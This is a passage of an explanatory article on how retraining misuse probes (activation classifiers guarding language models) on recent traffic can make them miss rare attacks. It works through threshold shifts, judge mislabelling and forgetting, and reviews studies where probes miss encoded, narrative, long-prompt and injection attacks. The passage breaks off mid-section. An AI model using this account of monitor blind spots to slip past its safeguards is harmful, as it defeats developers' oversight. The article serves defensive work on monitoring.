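# How retraining a misuse probe on recent traffic can lose rare attacks, and how to prevent it

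## Misuse probes, retraining, and what it means to lose coverage

A misuse probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags harmful requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI developers run probes on live conversations, where a flag can stop an answer or send the conversation to a slower, more accurate check. Users, attackers and models all change, so developers retrain their probes, and the easiest source of fresh data is recent user traffic. But a sample of traffic usually contains few or no examples of rare attacks. An earlier version of the probe may have learned them from prompts that testers wrote. If the next version trains on traffic alone, it can stop flagging those attacks without any drop in its average scores.

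### The linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces roughly as long as a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In the models that Tsatsos (2026) studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, each list has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A probe's backbone is the model whose activations the probe takes as input.

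A linear probe takes one list of activations, x, and turns it into a single score:

s = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The offset b moves all scores up or down together. The probe flags a prompt when s reaches a threshold. Training finds the w and b that give harmful examples high scores and benign examples low ones. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and changes in x at right angles to it don't affect the score. If harmful prompts that use a particular technique differ from benign ones only along some other direction, the probe misses them unless the training data include examples that turn w toward that direction.

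Developers use probes because they add very little computation. The backbone already computes its activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic has run on production traffic, and calculates the added computation for Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

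In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how well probes work when their training data contains no user traffic (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025). They trained the probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all the prompts from a written description of permitted and restricted content. The researchers then varied the prompts by translating them into other languages, encoding them in ciphers and inserting them into jailbreak templates (wordings meant to get a model past its safeguards). The harmful part of the test set contained about 4,000 dangerous questions, some altered with transformations that were not in the training data, and 2,500 prompts that human red-teamers had used to get a harmful response from a model.

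A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, because averaging dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage in a long text. A probe that scored every token, smoothed the scores and used the highest smoothed score did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The researchers gave an illustrative figure of 0.1% for the computation this probe adds, because the true figure is confidential. The red-teamers had attacked other classifiers, so the result does not extend to attacks aimed at the probe itself.

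### Why developers retrain

A probe doesn't change after training, so as its users change, new benign uses start to set off false alarms. The developer may also conclude that the probe has blocked too much. For example, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind a biology classifier for its model Claude Fable 5 to let more benign work through. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful content.

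Attacks change too. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reviewed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The most common techniques barely changed, but requests shifted from phishing towards work inside networks the attacker had already entered, and Anthropic expanded its probes in response.

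Updating the model that a probe reads can also make the probe less effective. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the model, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, did so in about 2%.

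Tsatsos found much less damage from changes that look heavier. When probes trained on four base models were applied to the reasoning and chat models built from them, AUC changed by only -0.011 to +0.027. The test data may explain part of the gap. Tsatsos tested mainly on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. Duan's one monitor built on XSTest was also the most robust, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 36% for the general harmfulness monitor. In Duan's checks, retraining on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which needs no labels, recovered nearly as much and was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair. After a backbone change, the probe therefore needs checking but only sometimes needs retraining.

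### One retraining cycle

A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a week, and its developer samples 200,000 of them (2%) at random. A judge, a language model instructed on what counts as harmful, labels each one harmful or benign. Common misuse makes up 0.1% of the traffic, so a judge that makes no errors would find about 200 positives. The developer then runs the sampled conversations through the backbone, records the activations, fits new probe weights, sets a threshold, and replaces the old probe.

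With so few positives, the judge needs to be very accurate. If it marks one benign conversation in a thousand as harmful, it adds about 200 false positives to the 200 true ones, and half of the "harmful" training examples are benign. For two of the three concepts in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) required two judges to agree with each test conversation's intended label and had people verify 30% to 40% of those samples by hand. Conversations from live traffic have no intended label, so only the hand check applies to them.

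Fitting a misuse probe is comparatively easy. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that training on yes-or-no labels worked about as well as training on scores from another classifier. They also used only a quarter of their data, because more examples did not improve the probe.

The threshold sets the probe's operating point, which is its false-positive rate (the share of benign prompts it flags) and its recall (the share of harmful prompts it flags). Lowering the threshold raises both. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic uses "safety margin" for the harmless requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution, and says it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets thresholds at which a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.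 On the invented service, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about 10,000 wrong flags a week, as many as there are conversations with common misuse.

A developer cannot assume that an old threshold will work on new data. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same thresholds caught between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from OR-Bench, another public dataset, because those prompts received lower scores.

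### Traffic and curated red-team sets

Recent traffic is the best available record of what users do now, including their real phrasing and new benign uses. Cunningham and colleagues name data closer to production traffic as one way to improve their classifiers. But recent traffic contains very few attacks. The compute estimates in the 2025 work on low-compute monitors are based on the assumption that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic.

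This need not be a problem for common misuse, where two hundred positives a week may well be enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and found that adding many negatives raised AUC by about 0.05 on average, compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Their tasks were detecting spam and dishonest answers, and they warn that spam is an easy concept for modern models. Checkervarty similarly found that, within one kind of conversation, a probe made half of its attainable gain after roughly 7 to 11 synthetic examples.

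The problem starts when the sample contains no examples of an attack. On the invented service, one kind of harmful request, hidden in encoded text, occurs once in 10 million conversations, or about once a week. A 2% sample includes that conversation in about one week out of fifty.

A curated red-team set has no such gap, because testers write or collect its prompts on purpose. The hypothetical developer's set has 2,000 prompts in 20 attack families of 100 each. An attack family is a group of harmful prompts that share a technique or format, such as multi-turn escalation or encoded text. The set doesn't represent what users do, since encoded requests make up 5% of it and 0.00001% of the traffic, which makes them 500,000 times as common in the set.

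A red-team set also goes out of date, because testers write against the models and defences of their own day and sort attacks by the categories they know. Guru and colleagues matched the banned accounts to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattack techniques, and found no entries in it for attacks that an AI agent chains together without human help. A red-team set built from that catalogue would have lacked the behaviour that, in their analysis, distinguished the most dangerous actor.

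Training on common attacks can partly protect against rare ones. Checkervarty trained probes on one type of conversation, such as moral dilemmas, and scored them on the other types. For detecting high-stakes situations, the AUC was 0.98 on synthetic conversations and 0.87 on real ones. For detecting replies that could injure a person, it was 0.86 and 0.75. Those last two scores are well above chance (0.5) but well below what the probe reached when trained on examples of every type. Because the study varied the type of conversation and not the attack family, the figures are weak evidence about encoded text in particular. They are still a reason to measure each attack family instead of assuming that performance on one carries over to another.

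### Coverage and coverage regression

Coverage is the list of a probe's recalls, one for each attack family, at a stated false-positive rate. For the invented developer, it is a list of 20 numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), whose findings informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models, similarly measures the share of missed attacks separately for short prompts, multi-turn conversations, long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks from automated red-teaming. To compare probes, the paper then combines these rates and the false-positive rates into one weighted error, so gains in some categories can offset a loss in another and make it hard to notice.

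Write R_f for the recall on family f. A coverage regression has occurred on that family when

R_f(new) − R_f(old) < 0

with both versions at the same false-positive rate. Suppose that the old probe flags 90 of the 100 encoded-text prompts and the new one flags 40. The difference is -0.50. Suppose also that the new version gains three percentage points on each of the other 19 families. Mean recall over the 20 families then goes up, by about a third of a percentage point, and a developer who looks only at the mean will take the new version for a slight improvement. Recall on the weekly traffic sample would not reveal the loss either, since in most weeks the sample holds no encoded request at all.

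The two versions need matching false-positive rates because changing the threshold changes recall on every attack family. A lower threshold in the new version flags more prompts of every kind and can hide a real loss of coverage, while a higher one reduces recall across the families even if the probe ranks prompts exactly as before. The rates also have to be measured on the same benign prompts. At one fixed threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound dangerous, so a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary instructions is a very different operating point from 1% on dangerous-sounding prompts.

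A probe can also miss attacks that earlier versions missed too. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If the old and new versions each flag 2 of 100 long-prompt attacks, recall is terrible, but R_f has not fallen, so there is no regression. To fix this, the developer needs something new, such as training examples of the missing kind or a different probe design. For Gemini, the researchers built probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens, so that a long harmless text no longer hides a short harmful passage. With a coverage regression, by contrast, the developer already had a probe that worked on the attack, and often still has the prompts used to train it.

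## How retraining on recent traffic makes a probe miss rare attacks

Retraining on recent traffic can make a probe stop detecting a family of attacks in five ways. The traffic sample may contain no examples of the attack. Benign users may do something similar to it. The threshold may rise. The judge may label the attack as benign. The developer may label only the conversations that the probe already flags. Several of these can happen in the same week, and they need different fixes. For example, adding stored attack prompts to the training data makes up for missing examples but does not by itself lower the threshold again.

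### The sample contains no examples of the attack

The encoded request reaches the hypothetical service about once a week and appears in each weekly sample an average of 0.02 times. A developer who kept every sample for a year would expect to have 52 × 0.02 = 1.04 examples, with a 0.98⁵², or about 35%, chance of having none. Collecting the ten or so examples that gave Checkervarty's probes half of their attainable gain would take about 500 weeks.

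An attack with no examples in the training sample has no effect on the new probe's weights, so the probe catches it only if it resembles harmful prompts that the sample does contain. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe, a small neural network that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, and tested it on three kinds of attack that its training data lacked. It missed 2% of the requests altered with known jailbreaks, 43% of those that a language model had rewritten as narratives, and 88% of those placed in very long prompts. When the researchers added long prompts to the training data, a probe of the same design missed 1% of the long-prompt attacks.

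Part of that last gap may come from the threshold, since the probe trained without long prompts flagged no long harmless prompts, while the probe trained with them flagged 1.2%. One of the designs built for long prompts, which scores short windows of tokens, missed only 3% of these attacks without having trained on any. So a probe can still catch a family of attacks that is missing from its training data, but the developer can't tell whether it does from traffic that doesn't contain that family.

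### Benign traffic shares a feature with the attack

A rare attack's absence from the retraining data does more harm when benign prompts resemble the attack. Suppose a probe reads only two features. The first, x₁, measures how strongly the prompt signals a harmful topic. The second, x₂, is 1 if the prompt contains encoded text and 0 otherwise. Encoding makes the topic harder to detect, so x₁ is 0.4 in an encoded attack and 1 in a plain one. The probe flags any prompt that scores above 0.

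The old probe, trained on the curated red-team set, has weights of 4 and 3 and an offset of −2. It catches both kinds of attack but also flags harmless prompts with encoded text, such as configuration files that programmers paste in. Those false alarms are the reason for retraining.

| Prompt | x₁ | x₂ | Old probe (4, 3) | Trained on traffic (4, 0) | Trained on traffic and encoded attacks (10, 0) |
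|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Benign, encoded | 0 | 1 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Plain attack | 1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +8 |
| Encoded attack | 0.4 | 1 | +2.6 | −0.4 | +2 |

Suppose the new sample has 1,000 harmless prompts with encoded text (x₂ = 1) and no encoded attacks. A logistic probe converts its score s into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). During training, each harmless example lowers a weight in proportion to p times the feature, and each harmful example raises it in proportion to (1 − p) times the feature. A harmless encoded prompt starts with a score of +1, so p is 0.73 and the prompt lowers the second weight strongly. No harmful prompt in the sample has x₂ = 1, so none raises that weight. It falls to about zero, and the encoded attack's score drops from +2.6 to −0.4.

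The retrained probe looks better on traffic because it no longer raises false alarms on encoded text and its recall on plain attacks is unchanged. The last column of the table shows that it didn't have to miss encoded attacks to remove those false alarms. A probe can classify all four kinds of prompt correctly if it gives the topic feature a much larger weight, but training would push it toward that weight only if the data included examples of encoded attacks.

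*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measured a similar effect on probes for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The usual training data for these probes are flawed because the injected text tends to come at predictable points in a conversation and to make the text longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

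To remove these shortcuts, the researchers added harmless conversations at the same points, harmless notices in the same formatting as the attacks, and attacks without the formatting. They kept the classifier the same and tested it on six open models. In applications that the probe had not trained on, the median share of harmless look-alikes it flagged fell from 81% to 10%, but the share of plain-text attacks it flagged also fell, from 89% to 58%. In applications that it had trained on, the share of plain-text attacks it flagged fell only from 97% to 96%.

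This is what we would expect from the two-feature example. When the training data include both the attack and its harmless counterpart, the probe learns another way to tell them apart, but that may not work in unfamiliar applications. However, the comparison uses a fixed threshold, at which the new probe also raised far fewer false alarms, so some of the fall in detection comes from the probe flagging fewer conversations overall. In those same applications, the new probe ranked plain-text attacks above matching clean conversations better than a standard probe did (an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78), so lowering the threshold would recover part of the loss.

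### The threshold goes up

A probe can start missing an attack even if the attack's scores never change. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rare family's scores follow one with mean 3.5 and the same standard deviation. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, and about 66% of the rare attacks score above it.

Then users start writing more varied prompts, and the standard deviation of the benign scores grows by 10%, to 1.1. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate would rise to about 0.25%, or 25,000 wrong flags a week on the hypothetical service instead of 10,000. The developer raises the threshold to 3.40 to bring the rate back to 0.1%, which lowers recall on the rare family to about 54%.

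Recall on common attacks falls much less, from 97% to 95% if their scores have a mean of 5. The rare family loses 12 points because its scores cluster around the threshold, where a small shift puts many of them below it. A probe that has seen few examples of a family often scores it in this middle range.

Developers have good reason to care more about false alarms than about misses, since nearly all traffic is benign. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. They used validation data that contained only short prompts, so multi-turn attacks, long-prompt attacks and jailbreaks did not affect the thresholds. A probe with a threshold chosen this way can miss more of these attacks without any increase in the measured error.

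The benign traffic used to set a probe's threshold also affects how many attacks it catches. Kale and Vishwanath first set thresholds to flag 1% of the normal text that agents read in the training applications. In new applications, their probe then caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 80%. When they kept the same weights and attacks but set the thresholds on normal text from the new applications, their probe caught 74% and the standard one caught 87%.

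This kind of loss may not count as a coverage regression, even though the deployed probe catches fewer attacks than it did the month before. The old probe would also need the higher threshold on the new traffic, and its recall would fall just as far.

### The judge labels the attack as benign

If a rare attack does turn up in the sample but the judge labels it benign, training on it makes the probe worse at catching such attacks. Under the old weights in the two-feature example, an encoded attack scores +2.6, which gives p = 0.93. The correct label would raise the weights in proportion to only 0.07, since the probe already classifies the attack correctly, while the wrong label lowers them in proportion to 0.93, about 13 times as much. The more confidently the old probe flagged an attack, the more strongly a wrong label pushes the weights down.

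The judge's wrong labels hardly matter for a family that appears once in 50 weeks, because one wrong label has little effect among 200,000 conversations. They matter more for somewhat less rare families. A family that makes up 1 in 100,000 conversations occurs about 100 times a week and contributes about 104 examples to a year of samples. If the judge recognises 30% of them, the training data contain 31 examples labelled harmful and 73 labelled benign. A logistic probe learns to match the frequency of the labels, so it would assign this family a probability of about 0.3 and let the attacks through. A larger sample labelled by the same judge would only reinforce that estimate.

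Judges make more errors on some families than on others. Kramár and colleagues used three Gemini models with a fixed prompt as classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short cyberattack requests but 21% of those rewritten as narratives. The smaller Flash Lite missed 11% and 42% of the same two groups, and 55% of the attacks in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, missed more than Flash in all five attack categories, although it raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions.

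The other evidence concerns judges that rate a model's responses instead of a user's prompts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses in the style of a story. Human annotators gave the rewritten versions the same labels as the originals. One judge missed 12% of the harmful responses before the rewrite and 36% after it. Two others also got worse, and a fourth did not. The set had only 50 harmful responses, and the largest change was 12 responses, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. Prompts in an attack family often share a format, so errors that depend on style will tend to affect whole families.

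Using several judges gives only limited protection against wrong labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks on four open models. For one judge and one of these models, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on responses that the other three had all misjudged. These numbers are too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because the human labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had called harmful, which excluded most of the easy benign cases, but they still show that agreement between judges does not prove a label is right.

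### Only flagged conversations get labels

A judge costs much more per conversation than a probe, so a developer may send it only the conversations that the probe flags. In many systems this happens by default, because flagged traffic already goes to a slower second check whose verdicts are convenient training labels. Attacks that the probe misses never reach that check, so they never enter the training data.

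In the earlier example, the rare family has a mean score of 3.5 and the threshold is 3.40. If 100 of these attacks arrive in a week, the probe flags 54, with an average score of about 4.2, and misses 46, with an average of about 2.6. A training set built from the flagged conversations therefore contains only the easier half of the family and omits the attacks the next version could learn from. If recall on a family falls to zero, the flagged conversations will contain no examples of it, so retraining on them will not restore recall.

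The developer gets no warning from the labels either, because the probe flagged every labelled conversation, so its recall on the labelled data is 100% by construction. The benign examples are all false alarms, and many will share features with attacks, like the encoded configuration files. Training on them lowers the weights of those features more than training on a random sample of benign conversations would.

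The human labelling for *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how limited budgets lead to this. One attack it covers makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of them harmless, so the researchers paid for labels only where an automatic judge had flagged harm. That was a reasonable way to count the judge's false positives, which was their aim, but it could not show how many harmful responses the judge had missed.

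*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) also aims to reduce cost. It proposes retraining a jailbreak detector on its own labels because human labels are expensive. In the simplest version of such a scheme, missed attacks do return to the training data, but they are labeled benign. Using a random sample labeled by something other than the probe avoids both problems, but for an attack that occurs once a week, the expected number of examples per sample is again 0.02.

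### Refitting from scratch or from the old weights

How much of an old skill a probe keeps after retraining also depends on where training starts. Refitting from scratch discards the old weights, while a warm start adjusts them to the new data.

For one common type of probe, this choice makes no difference to the result. A regularised logistic probe minimises

J(w, b) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

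where the sum runs over the training examples and y is +1 for harmful and −1 for benign. The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. This function has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. Training that runs to convergence ends at that point, whatever the starting weights and whatever the order of the examples. If such a probe loses an attack, the cause lies in what the data omit or mislabel, or in the threshold. A developer who puts the old attacks back gets exactly the probe that training on everything at once would have produced.

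The starting point matters when training stops early or has no penalty. Each example then changes the weights only along its own list of activations, x, so the total change is a combination of the new examples. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, write out the result for linear regression with more weights than examples:

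w_new = w_old + X⁺(y − X w_old)

The rows of X are the new examples, y holds their target scores, and X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which gives the smallest weight change that fits the new data. The weights do not change in directions perpendicular to all the new examples. For a logistic probe, the gradient of the loss on an example x is also a multiple of x, so plain gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged in those directions too.

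In the two-feature example, if nobody pastes encoded text for a week, x₂ is 0 in every conversation from that week. After a warm start, the second weight stays at 3, and the probe still catches encoded attacks as long as the other weights don't change much. Fitting the probe from scratch with a penalty sets the second weight to 0, so the probe misses those attacks.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, gradually removes this protection. If it multiplies them by 0.9999 at each step and each weekly retraining takes 1,000 steps, the second weight shrinks by about 10% a week, while the data hold the others in place. The encoded attack's score stays above the threshold for 20 retrainings and falls below it at the 21st, though nothing in that week's traffic would explain the loss.

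Real traffic gives less protection than this example suggests. The developer's sample has 200,000 conversations, and a list of activations has only a few thousand numbers, so the sample will vary to some degree along practically every direction. But weights change slowly along directions in which the traffic varies little, so a short warm start may leave those weights almost intact.

A warm start can also limit the damage when benign traffic shares a feature with the attack. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) studies linear classifiers trained with a weak pull towards their previous weights. Apart from overall scale, each round of training ends at the weights nearest to the old ones that classify every new example correctly with a margin of at least 1. If the old probe, with weights 4 and 3 and offset −2, has to stop flagging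 benign encoded text, the nearest solution has weights 4 and 2 and offset −3. This probe scores the encoded attack at +0.6, which is closer to the threshold than before but still high enough to catch it. The probe refitted from scratch scores the attack at −0.4 and misses it.

This is not guaranteed to last through many retrainings. The same paper proves that, if some set of weights handles all the tasks, no round of training moves the classifier further from such weights. But it also constructs sequences of tasks in which the classifier never gets close to them and forgets as much as possible. The more reassuring results apply when old tasks come back. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, show that forgetting shrinks to zero when a fixed set of separable tasks repeats in a cycle. A rare attack that appeared only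 in an old red-team set is not part of such a cycle unless the developer puts it there.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is a severe loss of old skills during new training. The name goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. They trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

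French attributes the problem to a network's use of a single set of weights for everything it has learned. Probes with hidden layers, such as Google's attention probes, also work this way. They convert the activations into intermediate values and compute a score from those. Ordinary chat and a rare attack can share the same intermediate values. When training adjusts these values to suit ordinary chat, it also changes the attack's score, even if the new data contain nothing like the attack. A warm start therefore protects a non-linear probe less reliably than a linear one.

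*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) reports this effect in detectors for attacks on the physical layer of communication networks. A small neural network that kept adapting to new attacks lost accuracy when an earlier attack reappeared. A copy that was not updated still caught the attacks it had trained on but could not detect new kinds. These detectors used network measurements rather than a language model's activations, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in a misuse probe.

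"Catastrophic forgetting" describes only some of the ways a misuse probe can lose an attack. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) splits forgetting in language models into selection error, where the stored examples represent past data poorly, and integration error, where new updates overwrite old knowledge. A regularised logistic probe trained to convergence has no integration error, because its final weights don't depend on its old ones. The term fits best when a developer warm-starts a non-linear probe and the new training overwrites what it had learned.

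Overwriting old weights does not explain misses caused by a higher threshold, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by a judge's wrong labels, which the probe learns as given. It also does not explain misses by a probe retrained from scratch. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their main probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. If a developer does this at every retraining, no old weights carry over, so methods that protect them from overwriting do not apply.

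## What experiments show about detectors trained without some attacks

No published study appears to have measured whether an activation probe stops catching attacks it used to catch after it is retrained on newer traffic. Some experiments train probes with and without particular attacks, but they build each probe separately instead of updating an old one. Others retrain a detector as new attacks arrive, but the detector reads web logs, program files or plain text, and its scores usually combine many kinds of attack.

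Google DeepMind's work on Gemini comes closest, because it concerns misuse probes and reports the misses for each family separately.

### Gemini probes with and without long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The standard training data contained synthetic multi-turn attacks and short attacks that security experts had curated and labelled. It also contained ordinary harmless prompts and harmless security questions that look like attacks.

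The test data also contained known jailbreaks, narratives written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and long attacks. The standard training data included none of these. To make the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or between large collections of code. They built long harmless prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. No prompt appeared in both the training and the test data.

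| Test prompts | In standard training data? | Attention probe | Attention probe with long prompts in training | Rolling-window probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | Yes | 9.98% | 9.40% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | Yes | 35.91% | 29.34% | 26.25% |
| Long attacks missed | No | 87.88% | 1.34% | 3.03% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | No | 2.40% | 3.33% | 2.41% |
| Narrative attacks missed | No | 43.39% | 35.50% | 42.46% |
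| Ordinary short prompts flagged | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | No | 0.0% | 1.17% | 1.23% |

A developer who tested the two attention probes only on short attacks would have found them about equally good. Even the paper's weighted error differed by only about one percentage point, at 3.53% for the probe that missed most long attacks and 2.38% for the one that caught nearly all of them.

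The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. It detected long attacks nearly as well without training on any as it did when trained on them, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Leaving long prompts out of training also saved money, since training on them cost 22 times as much.

However, a low miss rate on long attacks means little unless the false alarm rate is also known. One of the other designs caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

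Training on an attack family did not guarantee good recall either. The three probes in the table missed 26% to 36% of multi-turn attacks, which they had trained on, but only 2% to 3% of known jailbreaks, which they had not. The jailbreak prompts were altered versions of short attacks, so they may have kept enough of the original request for the probes to recognise. A developer therefore can't predict which families a new probe will miss just by listing those absent from its training data.

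These results compare training sets, and neither attention probe is an update of the other. The comparison therefore matches the case where a developer retrains a probe from scratch on new data that contains no long attacks. It doesn't measure how quickly a warm-started probe would lose the ability to detect them. It also leaves out a judge's labelling errors and changes in what ordinary users write.

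### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested linear probes on a wider range of attacks. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless text. Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which means training a probe on all the datasets except one, testing it on the missing one, and repeating this for each dataset.

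On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Across four models, the AUC dropped by 0.08 to 0.165.

Leaving a dataset out of training reduced accuracy much more for some datasets than for others. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, is entirely malicious, so accuracy on it equals recall. A probe trained on part of Mosscap caught 99.5% of its test prompts, while a probe trained without Mosscap caught 79.4%. The two figures come from different samples of the dataset, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 20 points.

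AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but when each was held out of training, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and only 43% of HarmBench. If a developer tested only on AdvBench, the probe would seem to cover direct harmful requests well.

How well a probe catches attacks missing from its training data also depends on the backbone and the layer it reads. InjecAgent contains instructions hidden in the output of tools that an AI agent uses. When Fomin left it out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B still caught 98.9% of these attacks, but the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe caught 29% when it read layer 50 and 65% when it read the final layer. A developer who changes the backbone or the layer can't assume that the new probe will catch unfamiliar attacks as well as the old one did.

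All these detection rates are for a fixed threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, which is 68 times the hypothetical service's rate of 0.1%. With a threshold high enough to meet the 0.1% rate, the probe would catch fewer attacks.

Each dataset has its own format, length and subject matter, so leaving one out removes more than an attack technique. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can do well in ordinary tests by recognising the source. Part of the drop when a dataset is left out therefore comes from losing this shortcut. A misuse probe could learn a similar shortcut if all its harmful examples came from red-teamers and all its harmless ones from users.

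Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, which is closer to what happens when a family of attacks disappears from the training data. Accuracy on direct harmful requests was 71% when only the tested dataset was left out, but 45% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out, because the probe had relied on training examples from one to detect attacks in the other.

For jailbreaks, removing the related dataset lowered accuracy only from 71% to 70%. This doesn't show that the probe doesn't need jailbreak examples, because several mixed datasets outside the category Fomin removed also contain jailbreaks. For prompt injections hidden in outside text, accuracy hardly changed (62.3% and 61.6%). On one dataset of email attacks, accuracy rose by 10 points after the related datasets were removed, so training on similar attacks doesn't always help.

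Adjusting how the probe was trained on its existing data did not make up for the missing datasets. Fomin tried seven adjustments, including giving small datasets more weight and balancing the attack categories. They changed average accuracy on held-out data by between -1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better versions might help more, but reweighting a traffic sample can't add an attack that the sample doesn't contain.

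David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by changing the text that the backbone reads. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and took the activations from the end of that instruction. On held-out attacks, average AUC rose by about 0.04 on Llama, 0.03 on Gemma and less than 0.01 on Qwen, where AUC was already high. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking whether the message was malicious.

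A different instruction, which only asked the model to read the message carefully, lowered the average AUC on Llama by just 0.004. But the AUC on Mosscap fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Gains on other datasets offset this loss, so the average barely reflected how much worse the activation probe had become at detecting one type of attack. The loss was not a coverage regression from retraining, since the researchers changed the instruction and Mosscap was absent from the training data both times.

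### Retraining on new attacks alone

The experiments on web-attack detection do track a detector through retraining. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers made of decision trees to recognise attacks in security logs. They collected the logs by attacking a practice web shop while automated scripts imitated ordinary users.

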